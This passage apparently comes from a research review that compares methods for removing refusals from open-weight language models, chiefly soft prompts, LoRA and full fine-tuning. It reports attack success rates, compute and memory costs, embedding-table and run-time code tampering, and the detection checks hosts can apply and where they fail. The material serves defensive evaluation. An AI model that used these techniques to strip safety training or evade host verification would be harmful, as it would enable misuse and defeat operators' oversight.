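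On OpenAI's biology tests, the trained gpt-oss model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but usually by small margins. The other open-weight models hadn't had the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

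According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached its "High" threshold in either subject. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets, better tools or further pretraining might have improved the model's performance. The conclusion also applies only to gpt-oss, and removing refusals from a more capable model in the same way would expose more harmful capabilities.

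The 73% completion rate that Siu and colleagues later measured on gpt-oss-120b doesn't contradict this, because AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, while OpenAI assessed whether the model could contribute to severe harm that was otherwise out of reach.

Other developers have adopted similar tests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes "refusal-suppressed variants" that the company used to estimate what its open-weight model could do without safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Such conclusions depend on what others have already released, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small increases could still add up to a dangerous level of capability.

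### Hosted fine-tuning

Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model chooses the data and training method and decides how to use the model, all without a provider seeing any of it. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider can inspect the customer's examples before training, test whether the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests before giving the customer access, and filter requests and answers afterwards. Customers never receive the weights, so they can't edit them directly to remove refusals or pass on a copy of the model.

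Fine-tuning services differ in how much control they give customers. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, they could change only one training setting, the number of passes through the data. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers supply their own loss functions and training loops. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) places hosted fine-tuning between ordinary access and open weights. Hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than a service that only answers requests, but the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off.

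These advantages depend on the provider using them. When Murphy and colleagues ran their experiments, Google's Vertex AI service did not screen training data for harmful content. OpenAI did, as did Amazon, which hosted Claude 3 Haiku, but their screening failed to stop the attacks. A provider that discovers such a failure can withdraw the fine-tuned model and improve its checks, while the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

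## Soft prompts and fine-tuning compared in strength and cost

Two studies compared soft prompts and fine-tuning on the same models and reached opposite conclusions about strength and cost. Schwinn and colleagues found that a universal soft prompt worked slightly better than fine-tuning and used a quarter of the memory. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) got weaker results from soft prompts than from fine-tuning, and each soft-prompt run cost about seven to eight times as much as a fine-tuning run. Each study put more effort into the method that performed better, so neither settles the question.

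### The two experiments

Schwinn and colleagues compared the two methods only on Llama 2. They tested a universal soft prompt trained on 130 requests and a LoRA adapter trained on 100 harmful conversations on the same 390 or so new requests. After 50 iterations of fine-tuning, the model complied with 88.8% of them. The soft prompt matched that rate after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90, or about 19 more requests than fine-tuning. Answers produced with the soft prompt also had significantly higher toxicity scores than the fine-tuned model's.

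Hossain and colleagues used their benchmark, TamperBench, to test 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion weights. Eight of the nine attacks were kinds of fine-tuning, including full fine-tuning, LoRA and three versions of jailbreak-tuning. The ninth was a soft prompt. For each model and fine-tuning attack, a program tried 40 combinations of training settings. The researchers discarded every run that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%, and reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest.

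The strongest fine-tuning attack averaged 0.84 across the models, full fine-tuning on harmful examples 0.82, and LoRA 0.81. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. In an earlier version of the paper, Hossain and colleagues describe the soft prompts' effect on models with 7 to 8 billion weights as comparatively mild. The fine-tuning attacks in that version used much less harmful data (LoRA had 64 examples instead of 1,350), so the soft prompts looked mild even compared with weaker fine-tuning attacks.

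### One soft prompt per request

Hossain and colleagues don't say whether their soft prompts were individual or universal. They were probably individual, because the method comes from *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024), which trained a separate soft prompt for each harmful request. The large amount of compute required also suggests individual prompts, since these need a new training run for every request in the test, while a universal prompt needs only one.

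This would explain most of the disagreement about how much computation the two methods need. Suppose the test had 60 requests, as in Murphy and colleagues' work, and that training a separate soft prompt for each took as much computation as 7.5 fine-tuning runs. One soft prompt would then take an eighth as much computation as a fine-tuning run. Training soft prompts would take less computation for three requests, but fine-tuning once would take less for 30. A universal soft prompt avoids this trade-off.

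The effect of individual training on strength is less obvious. Fitting a soft prompt to one request should be easier, but the prompt can also fit the agreeable opening so closely that the rest of the answer suffers. By the stricter counts, Schwinn and colleagues' individual soft prompts did worse on Llama 2 than their universal ones did on the requests they were trained on.

In Schwinn and Geisler's tests, the success rate of soft prompts depended heavily on the number of tries. They attacked two models hardened with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal activations when it starts to produce something harmful. The defence's developers had reported that soft prompts succeeded only 15.7% of the time against one model and 9.6% against the other. Schwinn and Geisler made simple changes to how the soft prompts were trained and raised these rates to 57.2% and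 51.7%. When they generated 20 responses to each request and counted a request as a success if any response succeeded, the rate was 100% for both models.

Lenient scoring alone doesn't explain these rates. Schwinn and Geisler used a language model as the judge and checked some of its decisions by hand. Of 20 responses the judge had labelled harmless, three were harmful. They also found one harmless response labelled harmful, but other responses to the same request were harmful.

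So the same kind of attack on the same model can appear to fail nine times out of ten or to succeed every time. If Hossain and colleagues scored only one response per request, their soft prompts did not benefit from repeated tries, and that alone could make a strong attack look weak.

### How much effort went into each method

Schwinn and colleagues tried five ways of updating the soft vectors and kept the most stable, but their fine-tuning baseline was a single small run. Jailbreak-tuning later did much better than plain fine-tuning on the same harmful examples, so a single run is weak evidence of what fine-tuning can do.

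The 93.6% also comes from partway through the soft prompt's training. Fine-tuning's 88.8% is about the same as the rates for the final soft prompts of one and five vectors, and far above the 66.9% for the final twenty-vector one. A trainer could keep an earlier, better soft prompt, but could do the same with checkpoints of a fine-tuned model. Schwinn and colleagues don't say whether the 93.6% is a cumulative rate.

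The claim that the soft prompt needed fewer iterations also doesn't show that it needed less computation, because an iteration involves different amounts of work in the two methods. In Schwinn and colleagues' formula for universal soft prompts, each iteration averages the loss over all 130 training requests, so thirty iterations would involve 3,900 requests, counting repeats. The whole fine-tuning run involved about 500 conversations, but these were probably much longer than a request with a one-line opening, so the two methods may have processed similar amounts of text.

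Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, gave each fine-tuning attack 40 attempts per model but tested only one fixed soft-prompt configuration, because each soft-prompt run took so much computation. If a soft-prompt run took 7.5 times as much computation as a fine-tuning run, each fine-tuning attack still received about five times as much in total. Schwinn and Geisler raised their success rates by more than 40 points just by changing how they trained the soft prompts, so a single configuration may fall well short of what the method can do.

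Taking the best of 40 attempts also inflates the winning score. If 40 runs differed only by chance, the best would on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.05, that adds 0.11 to the score. The inflation is probably smaller here because most of the 40 attempts differed by more than chance, but the soft prompt's score has no such inflation.

### Compliance and useful detail

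The two studies also measured different things. Schwinn and colleagues' keyword check registers only whether the model refused, while StrongREJECT also grades the quality of an answer. Because a refusal scores 0, the average StrongREJECT score is

*S* = *c* × *q*

where *c* is the share of requests that the model answers and *q* is the average score of those answers. A model that answers 88.8% of requests with an average quality of 0.5 scores only 0.44. The same behaviour would count as 88.8% in one study and 0.44 in the other.

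Since *q* can't exceed 1 in this formula, an average score of 0.84 means that models answered at least 84% of requests, and probably more. Fine-tuning in Hossain and colleagues' study therefore produced compliance in roughly the same range as the best soft prompts on Llama 2, and the answers were of high quality.

Fine-tuning has an advantage on this measure because its training targets are usually complete answers rather than just openings that agree to the request. A soft prompt could also be trained on complete answers, but it would then need more data and lose one of its attractions.

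### Differences between the models

Soft prompts may work less well on most of the models in TamperBench because those models are newer than Llama 2, which dates from 2023. The 58% that Dubey and colleagues got on Llama-3.1-8B gives this some support. But newer models don't resist soft prompts in general. Dubey and colleagues reached 95% on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% on a hardened Llama 3 model.

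The fine-tuning averages also depend on the mix of models, since some of the 21 are base models. Hossain and colleagues read ten responses from each of several models before and after LoRA training on harmful data. Before training, the base version of the 1-billion-weight Llama model continued the text instead of replying in nine of ten cases. After training, it gave some kind of reply in eight. It refused nothing either time, so the improvement came from learning to answer questions. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion weights went from three refusals in ten to none, which is closer to what most people mean by removing safeguards. Ten responses are too few for precise rates, and some of the replies were harmless.

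Mistral-7B-Instruct again had few refusals to remove. In the earlier version of the paper, it scored 0.65 before any attack and at most 0.89 afterwards. A fair comparison would report how much each method raises the score on models that reliably refuse.

Of these explanations, effort and scoring seem the most important. Either could produce a gap as large as the studies report, and both favoured the winning method each time. The age of the models probably matters less. My best guess is that fine-tuning with a thorough search works better for getting detailed answers, since it trains on whole answers and can change how the model processes each request. A well-trained soft prompt may work nearly as well when the model already has the knowledge and only has to start answering.

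*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compares five attacks through the input with six that modify a model's weights or internal activations. The success of the modifying attacks predicted the success of new input attacks and gave a cautious estimate of it. A developer who tests a model by fine-tuning it is therefore less likely to underestimate what a written jailbreak could achieve. But this result groups weight changes with activation changes, so it doesn't rank fine-tuning against soft prompts. Ranking them would require testing both on the same models and requests, with the same judge and computing budget, and tuning the settings of each.

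### Training on harmless data

Taraghi and colleagues compared prompt-based and adapter methods under much more equal conditions, but with harmless training data. They tested prompt tuning, P-tuning, LoRA and IA3, an adapter method that learns to scale some of the model's internal activations up or down. They trained each combination of model, method and settings three times, for 264 tuned models in all. They excluded ten that failed to run properly and 19 that had lost too much conversational ability, leaving 235.

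The prompt-based methods lowered safety in more categories of harmful request than LoRA and IA3 did. P-tuning reduced the average safety score in all 11 categories and prompt tuning in seven, while LoRA and IA3 each improved it in six. IA3's results also varied least, with a standard deviation of about 3 points on the 100-point safety scale, compared with almost 11 for P-tuning. In direct comparisons, IA3 significantly outperformed both prompt-based methods, while LoRA significantly outperformed only P-tuning.

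The effect depended heavily on the model. Before tuning, Mistral gave safe responses to only 55% of harmful requests, compared with 94% for Llama 3. LoRA and IA3 often improved Mistral's safety, and P-tuning produced some of the largest drops in the study. Another 96 models tuned on programming tasks showed the same general ranking of methods, so the ranking isn't specific to conversation data.

Taraghi and colleagues suggest that learned input vectors may bypass safeguards because they alter the model's input directly, while adapters leave more of the original safety training intact. Alternatively, unfamiliar vectors may disturb refusals regardless of what they were trained for. Dubey and colleagues broke refusals by adding untrained noise to embeddings, so a soft prompt trained to write friendly replies might weaken refusals somewhat just because it is unusual input.

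These results don't measure how well the methods remove refusals when that is the goal. The training never rewarded compliance with a harmful request, so any loss of safety was a side effect. A method with mild side effects can still be very effective when used to remove refusals. LoRA, for example, often left safety unchanged or improved it when the training data was harmless, but when Hossain and colleagues used it with harmful examples, the average StrongREJECT score was 0.81.

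Even the results for harmless training depend on how the researchers choose their settings. Taraghi and colleagues mostly used common settings, and Llama 3's safety barely changed. Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that made each model most harmful. In the earlier version of their paper, the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 tuned this way had average scores between 0.41 and 0.62. A company that tunes a model for ordinary reasons is more likely to get results like Taraghi and colleagues', although an unlucky choice of settings could give worse ones. The results are also uncertain because some of the broken models that were excluded might have been the least safe.

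### Why fewer trained numbers save so little computation

A twenty-vector soft prompt has 51 times fewer numbers than the small LoRA adapter described earlier. Training it reduces compute by much less than that, because most of the computation in each training step doesn't depend on how many numbers the trainer updates.

Training a soft prompt at the input still requires backpropagating through every frozen layer. LoRA requires nearly the same backward pass if every layer has an adapter. With adapters only in the upper layers, LoRA could even take less compute than a soft prompt, because backpropagation could stop at the lowest adapter.

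A rough count shows how similar the two methods are. Running one token forward takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Carrying the gradient back takes about two more. Full fine-tuning then needs another two to work out how each weight itself should change. For a model with 7 billion weights this gives

Full fine-tuning: 6 × 7 billion = 42 billion operations per token

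Soft prompt or LoRA: 4 × 7 billion = 28 billion operations per token

LoRA also processes its own 4.2 million parameters, at six operations each, which adds about 0.1% to the computation. The two methods therefore need almost the same amount of computation, about a third less than full fine-tuning.

Training a soft prompt can take more compute per example than LoRA, because the prompt's vectors take up positions in the input. For a 40-token request with a 20-token target opening, LoRA processes 60 positions, while a 20-vector soft prompt raises the total to 80, a third more. The soft prompt takes less compute if it trains on a short opening and LoRA trains on a full answer. With a 300-token answer, LoRA would process 340 positions, more than four times the soft prompt's 80. But that saving comes from the shorter target, and LoRA can train on short targets too.

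### Memory

The same reasoning casts doubt on the usual explanation for Schwinn and colleagues' memory result. A common training setup uses about 16 bytes per trained parameter, including the gradient and optimizer state, or 64 MiB for the small LoRA adapter and 1.25 MiB for the soft prompt. The frozen model takes up about 13 GiB in either case, and the difference between the two methods is less than half a percent of that.

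So the number of trained parameters can't explain a fourfold difference in memory, even if Schwinn and colleagues' adapter was several times larger than this one. They had also compressed the frozen weights for fine-tuning, which should have lowered its memory use. The training text is a more likely cause, because training must store many intermediate results from the forward pass until the gradients are computed. The number of these results grows with the length of the examples and the number processed at once. LoRA also stores some inputs that a frozen layer doesn't need. The saving was real in that experiment, but it would probably be much smaller with examples of equal length.

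Soft prompts and LoRA both need much less memory than full fine-tuning. Training all 7 billion weights at 16 bytes each takes more than 100 GiB, not counting intermediate results. For someone with one consumer graphics card, the memory saved by avoiding full fine-tuning matters far more than the choice between a soft prompt and LoRA.

### Data, storage and use

Both methods have undone refusals in some models using about ten harmful requests, but more data can help fine-tuning. When Hossain and colleagues increased LoRA's training set nearly 50-fold, from 64 harmful examples to 3,000, the best StrongREJECT score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose modestly, from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

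Individual soft prompts together take up less space than the LoRA adapter only if there are no more than 51 of them. Storage hardly matters to an attacker in either case, though a small file is easier to share and for a defender to overlook.

Each use of a soft prompt takes up space in the model's context, the limited amount of input it can process at once. A soft prompt of twenty positions adds two-thirds to the length of a 30-token question but very little to a long document. In a long conversation, the soft vectors compete with more tokens for attention. LoRA uses no context, so someone who expects to ask thousands of questions would probably prefer it.

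A trained soft prompt or LoRA adapter is unlikely to work on an unrelated model. A soft prompt's vectors only have meaning for the layers they were trained with, and a model with a different embedding size can't accept them. A LoRA adapter also has to match the shape of the weight matrices it modifies. Either might still work on a closely related model, such as another version tuned from the same base model. The method is much easier to reuse. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned all 21 models on the same harmful examples, so a new model requires another training run but no new data.

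### Effects on general ability

Fine-tuning can badly damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on lost ability and selected only for harmfulness, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score by about 41 percentage points. A model this damaged may comply with every request but be of little use. The scores of 0.81 to 0.84 exclude such cases, which shows that an attacker can avoid this damage by searching for good settings.

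The limit is approximate. A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly may fall to 36% and still qualify, but a score based on the 560 questions used has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could decide some borderline cases. The researchers also checked whether MMLU-Pro was a reasonable stand-in for other abilities. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

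A soft prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so removing it restores all the model's original abilities. But an attacker needs those abilities while the soft prompt is in use, when they are less certain to remain. One of Dubey and colleagues' models became less compliant with soft prompts, apparently because its answers lost coherence. Running a test like MMLU-Pro with a universal soft prompt in place would show whether this is common. It would also let researchers set the same limit on lost ability for soft prompts and fine-tuning.

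In the table, "measured" means an experiment tested the point directly, and "inferred" means the point follows from how the methods work or from a calculation. The sizes assume a model with 7 billion weights, a soft prompt of twenty vectors and the small LoRA adapter.

| Point of comparison | Soft prompt | Fine-tuning | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with new requests, Llama 2 | 93.6% partway through training, 66.9% to 89.7% at the end | 88.8% with one small LoRA run | Measured by Schwinn and colleagues, by keyword |
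| StrongREJECT score, newer models | Comparatively mild effect at 7 to 8 billion weights | 0.81 to 0.84 on average over 21 models | Measured by Hossain and colleagues, with one soft-prompt configuration against 40 for fine-tuning |
| Safety after harmless training | Fell more often | Held up better with LoRA and IA3 | Measured by Taraghi and colleagues |
| Harmful examples | About 10 requests with agreeable openings | About 10 requests with full answers | Measured on a few models, in separate studies |
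| Cost of a whole test | 7 to 8 fine-tuning runs | 1 run | Measured; individual training as the reason is inferred |
| Computation per token in training | About 28 billion operations | About 28 billion for LoRA, 42 billion for full fine-tuning | Inferred |
| Training memory | A quarter of LoRA's in one experiment | More than 100 GiB for full fine-tuning | First figure measured, second inferred |
| Storage | 160 KiB per soft prompt | 8 MiB for LoRA, about 13 GiB for a full copy | Inferred |
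| Context used per query | 20 positions | None | Inferred |
| Use of the trained file on another model | Unlikely, except on close relatives | Unlikely, except on close relatives | Inferred |
| General ability | Returns fully without the soft prompt; uncertain while it is in use | Can collapse, but a search finds settings that keep the loss within 10% | Measured for fine-tuning, mostly inferred for soft prompts |

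## Which checks on inputs, weights and outputs would notice each method

People who run a downloaded model can skip any check because they choose the program that runs it. They can leave out a filter, load an adapter or feed in vectors without anyone else seeing. The checks described here restrain only people who use a model on someone else's computer.

A downloader may still want to know whether someone else has tampered with the copy, since many people run copies that have passed through a third party. Yang and colleagues report that the official Llama 2 chat model had about 1.41 million downloads in March 2024. An unofficial version from a single uploader, quantized to save memory by storing the weights at lower precision, had about 248,000.

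A host has much more control. It decides what enters the model, which files the server loads and which answers go out, so it can check all three.

### Text filters

A text filter is a classifier or a set of rules that a host applies to a written request before the model processes it. The filter can't detect a soft prompt, but it may still block an openly harmful request that a customer sends with one, just as it would without the soft prompt.

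According to NVIDIA's documentation, submitted vectors skip the tokenizer and embedding look-up that text passes through, and the server checks only that they have a valid encoding and size. The server therefore never turns the vectors into text that a filter could check.

A customer can also send the request as vectors, which leaves the filter no text to check. According to vLLM's documentation, its chat interface accepts vectors in any message, including the system message, mixed with text in any order. Callers who send vectors to its completions interface are supposed to supply the whole formatted conversation, including the system prompt. A host that relies on a written safety instruction therefore can't assume that the instruction reaches the model.

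The simplest remedy is to accept only text or token numbers, which excludes soft prompts that customers bring with them. This is vLLM's default.

### Comparing vectors with the embedding table

A host that does accept vectors can test whether each one matches an entry in the embedding table. If the rows of the table are *e*₁ to *e*ᵥ, a submitted vector *s* passes only if

*s* = *e*ᵢ for some row *i*

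Ordinary text passes this test because its vectors are copies of rows in the embedding table, as long as both sides store them at the same precision. The host also learns the token number *i* for each position, so it can turn the vectors back into text and apply its usual filter. The test takes little compute. Comparing a vector of 4,096 numbers with 32,000 rows takes about 131 million comparisons, while a model with 7 billion weights does about 7 billion multiplications to process one token.

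But the rule also removes most of the reasons for accepting vectors. Any input that passes could have been sent as text, and sending it as vectors doesn't keep it private, since anyone with the embedding table can reverse the look-up. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) uses vectors outside the table to hide the wording of a company's system prompt while keeping its effect. An exact-match rule would block this legitimate use, along with any soft prompt trained for an ordinary task. A host that wants to allow such uses could instead approve particular soft prompts after testing them and reject all others.

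A looser rule would also accept vectors that are close to a row of the embedding table but don't match it exactly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey et al., 2023) found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, which suggests that a similarity threshold might separate the two.

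But some trained vectors stay close to real tokens, including those in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* and the successful attacks in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*. A threshold loose enough to be useful would let many vectors like these through.

### Images and audio

A threshold would also reject legitimate input to models that process images or sound. Such a model usually has an encoder, a separate network that turns a picture or recording into vectors. These vectors enter the language model among the text embeddings, and they don't have to resemble the embeddings of words.

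*Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) compared the vectors that a speech adapter produced from 200 recordings with the vectors for real tokens. The median similarity between a speech vector and its closest token was between 0.11 and 0.14, while the median between a real token and its closest neighbor in the vocabulary was between 0.55 and 0.63. A host that flagged every vector far from all tokens would therefore flag ordinary speech. Vector length didn't reliably separate the two groups either.

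A better rule is to apply the embedding-table check according to where the vectors come from. If customers upload an image or audio file and the host runs the encoder, the host can exempt the resulting vectors. Customers then control only the file, which gives them less freedom than choosing the vectors directly.

This rule fails if customers run the encoder themselves. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* lists image or audio encoders and document-retrieval systems as ordinary sources of submitted vectors. An answer in the vLLM forum thread *How does vllm process multimodal embedding requests*, apparently from an automated assistant, describes the same option for image, video and audio embeddings. The host receives only numbers and can't tell whether an encoder or a training run produced them. The host could require the original files, or accept vectors only from an encoder service that signs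 its output.

### Reading a soft prompt as words

A host could try to find out what unfamiliar vectors do instead of rejecting them. Listing the nearest vocabulary tokens sometimes gives a hint. Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of them on nature and science, and often found "science", "technology" and "engineering" among the nearest words.

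The words nearest to a soft prompt are an unreliable guide to what it does. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts that solved one task while their nearest words spelled out an unrelated text. They used a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights, five classification tasks and 62 texts, some of them instructions for other tasks and some random sentences. For judging whether a film review was positive, the nearest words had an average overlap score of 98% with the chosen text. Accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.4% for soft prompts trained without regard to their nearest words. Overlap scores were at least 94% on four of the five tasks and 86% on the fifth.

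This is possible because many different vectors have the same nearest word. These vectors all look the same in a list of nearest words, but the model receives the vectors themselves and can respond differently to each. Khashabi and colleagues found the mismatch easier to produce in larger models and with longer prompts. With prompts of only four vectors, the overlap score fell below 60%. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, so the trend with size suggests that nearest words are an even worse guide to what a prompt does in modern models.

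Other researchers have used language models to describe soft prompts. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) introduced InSPEcT, which copies the model's internal representation of a soft prompt into a second run that generates a description of the task. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill made thousands of soft prompts of twenty vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, paired each with a written description of its task, and fine-tuned a copy of the model to produce the description from the vectors.

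On new classification tasks, the translator's output included 80% of the correct category labels on average, while InSPEcT's included none. The translator did less well on a broader range of tasks, where its descriptions had a similarity of 0.43 to the correct ones (1 means the same meaning), compared with 0.27 for InSPEcT. When given to the model as written prompts, the translations kept an average of 32% of the soft prompts' performance.

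A translation that loses two-thirds of the effect could easily leave out the part a defender cares about. The translator was also trained on ordinary tasks, and Kongsomjit and colleagues didn't test it on soft prompts that undo refusals. A suspicious translation would be a good reason to investigate a soft prompt, but a harmless-looking translation isn't enough to approve it.

Replacing the vectors with their nearest words may be more useful than using those words to describe them. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, suggest mapping altered embeddings back to the nearest tokens to recover the original input. If the host passes only those tokens to the model, a text filter can examine the model's entire input. This would probably destroy most soft prompts, since their effect depends on not being ordinary tokens. It would also destroy legitimate soft prompts, images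 and audio, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test the replacement.

### File hashes and signatures

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a host can detect it by computing a hash of the stored model and comparing it with the hash of the approved version. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single bit of a 13 GiB model file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

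Full fine-tuning, merging a LoRA adapter and abliteration all change the weight file, so its hash changes too, however small the change and whether or not it affects the model's answers. Unlike a classifier, a hash comparison has a negligible error rate, but it doesn't show what changed. A harmless quantized copy fails the check in the same way as a copy with its refusals removed. The developer's hash therefore doesn't help someone who downloads a quantized model unless the developer also published that version.

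Someone who replaces a model on a download page might also replace the hash beside it, so a hash is only as trustworthy as its source. Developers can address this with a digital signature. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved this exact file, but the model may still be unsafe, since an uploader can sign a tampered model with their own key.

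Neither check detects a soft prompt that arrives with a request, because the model file stays the same.

### Tampering with the embedding table

Storing a soft prompt in the embedding table under an ordinary token, as Yang and colleagues did, changes the model's weight file. Anyone can then put the soft vector into the input by typing that token, without an interface that accepts vectors.

Storing the soft vector as a row in the model's embedding table defeats two of the input checks. A host that accepts only text will still pass the corresponding token to the model. An embedding-table check will also miss the vector if it uses the tampered file's table, because the vector is now one of the rows. The host has to compare against the developer's original table.

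When Yang and colleagues describe the weights as unchanged, they mean the weights outside the table. The table is part of the model file, so an ordinary file hash should reveal the edit, though they didn't test this. A single row has 4,096 numbers, less than a millionth of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model, but a hash detects a change that small as reliably as it detects a complete retraining.

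Tests of general ability are much less sensitive. Yang and colleagues ran the original and tampered models on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, and the two models got identical scores. The edited token presumably never appeared in the questions, and without it both models perform the same calculations.

Someone who downloads a quantized copy can't verify it against the original model's hash, but could compare its embedding table with the original's row by row. Rounding shifts many rows slightly, while a replaced row would probably differ far more than the rows around it. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change the table, so a large difference calls for further investigation but doesn't prove tampering.

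### Checking everything the server loads

A weight check can miss changes to the files distributed with the weights. Yuan and colleagues added code to these files that altered the embeddings of certain words at run time, without changing the weights or the text of the request. Across six open-weight models, the method got harmful answers to an average of 96% of 150 questions, although the search needed about 42 attempts per question on average. Yuan and colleagues recommend hashing the distributed files and scanning them for code that intercepts the model's calculations. Detecting run-time steering also requires checking the code.

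A host that checks only the base model's hash would find the approved file intact even if the server ran it with a separate LoRA adapter that removes refusals. Separate LoRA adapters are more common than separate soft prompts. Taraghi and colleagues examined 49,982 public Hugging Face repositories that contained an adapter's configuration file. LoRA accounted for 48,007 of them (96%), prompt tuning for 640, prefix tuning for 608 and P-tuning for 448. These counts don't include adapters that people merged before uploading, but they show that separate files are a normal way to share LoRA adapters.

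The operator can keep a list of hashes for everything the server loads (weights, adapters, tokenizer, configuration, chat template and code) and have the server refuse any file that isn't on it. The list can also cover a soft prompt that the operator stores as a file and adds to every request, but not vectors that customers send later.

Hashing files on disk also doesn't show what the server loaded. Attestation uses hardware to address this. A processor hashes the software as the machine starts, the software can add hashes of the model files it loads, and the processor signs the record with a key held in the hardware. A customer or auditor then compares the signed record with the approved list. This is useful when the person relying on the check doesn't control the server, but it covers only what the record includes. If the record includes the base model but not an adapter, the check misses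 the adapter, just as a hash of the base file would.

### Rerunning the model

A verifier can also run the approved model on the same input and test whether it would have produced the recorded result. This might reveal any unapproved change that affects the calculation, whether it is in the weights, an adapter, the code or a hidden prompt.

An exact comparison usually isn't possible, because honest runs can diverge. Computers round the result of each addition, and different chips or batch sizes add numbers in a different order. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one request on the same software gave 80 different answers, even though the model always picked its most probable token. A verifier has to tolerate these differences and still detect real changes.

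*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with a record of the model's activations. For every 32 tokens of the answer, the host records the 128 largest activation values after the last layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. Large values are less sensitive to rounding. The verifier reruns the approved model on the complete text and counts how many of the values differ in approximate size.

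TOPLOC's verifier rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 values differ. Honest runs on different chips and software differed in at most 28 values. Secretly adding a written instruction to the request, even a very short one, changed at least 67, and using a different model changed at least 125. TOPLOC therefore made no errors in these tests.

Ong and colleagues didn't test soft prompts or fine-tuned versions of the same model. A hidden soft prompt that turned a refusal into an answer would probably change the activations at least as much as a short written instruction. It is less certain that fine-tuning would change them as much, and Ong and colleagues warn that slight updates to a model and minor changes to a prompt are much harder to detect.

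Karvonen and colleagues point out a more basic limit of activation records. They confirm that the approved model produces these activations when it processes the text, but not that it wrote the text. Their Token-DiFR method checks the choice of each token instead. A model gives every possible next token a score, *ℓ*. A common way of sampling adds a random number *g* to each score, multiplied by a temperature *T* that controls how varied the answers are, and picks the token with the highest total:

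*z* = *ℓ* + *T* × *g*

If the host and verifier use the same random seed, they get the same random numbers. The verifier calculates the totals with the approved model and subtracts the total of the token the host reported from the highest total. The difference is zero when they agree. Suppose the approved model gives "I cannot" a total of 9.0 and an agreeable opening 3.5. If the host's model produced the agreeable opening, the difference is 5.5, much more than rounding would usually cause. (These numbers are invented, and treat each opening as one token.)

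In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR separated a model quantized to 4 bits from the approved version almost perfectly after 300 tokens, and a related method that compares activations needed two tokens. Smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect reliably. The experiments covered quantization, sampling settings and software faults, but not loss of refusals.

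A model without its refusals may behave almost normally on harmless questions, so random checks of ordinary traffic could miss it. It should differ most from the approved model at the start of answers to requests that the approved model refuses, so a verifier looking for lost refusals should include such requests in its sample.

These checks detect departures from the agreed calculation, and whether a soft prompt counts as one depends on who added it. If someone at the host secretly inserts the vectors, rerunning the model on the written request should give a different result. If a customer submits them openly through a permitted interface, they are part of the recorded input, so the rerun reproduces the harmful answer and the check detects no discrepancy.

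The verifier also needs to be independent of the server it checks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate verification server with its own hardware and software. This server is mainly meant to stop someone from smuggling a model's weights out inside ordinary answers, but the same comparison also flags faults and other unexpected behaviour, which could include an unapproved adapter.

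Cryptographic proofs would give a stronger guarantee, because they can show mathematically that the host performed the stated calculation. The systems that Ong and colleagues review are still far too slow. One needed 986 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days.

### Classifying the answers

An output classifier judges the text of the answer, so it applies equally to soft prompts, fine-tuning and written jailbreaks without having to identify the method. It should receive only text, because Schwinn and colleagues showed that soft prompts can work against a safety classifier too when they reach its input.

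Yuan and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta released in 2024. They report an accuracy of 93.9% and a false positive rate of 4%, compared with 80.5% and 15.2% for GPT-4. The "accuracy" figures are probably F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful answers that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. If half the test answers were harmful, an F1 score of 0.939 and a false positive rate of 4% would mean that Llama Guard 3 caught about 92% of the harmful ones.

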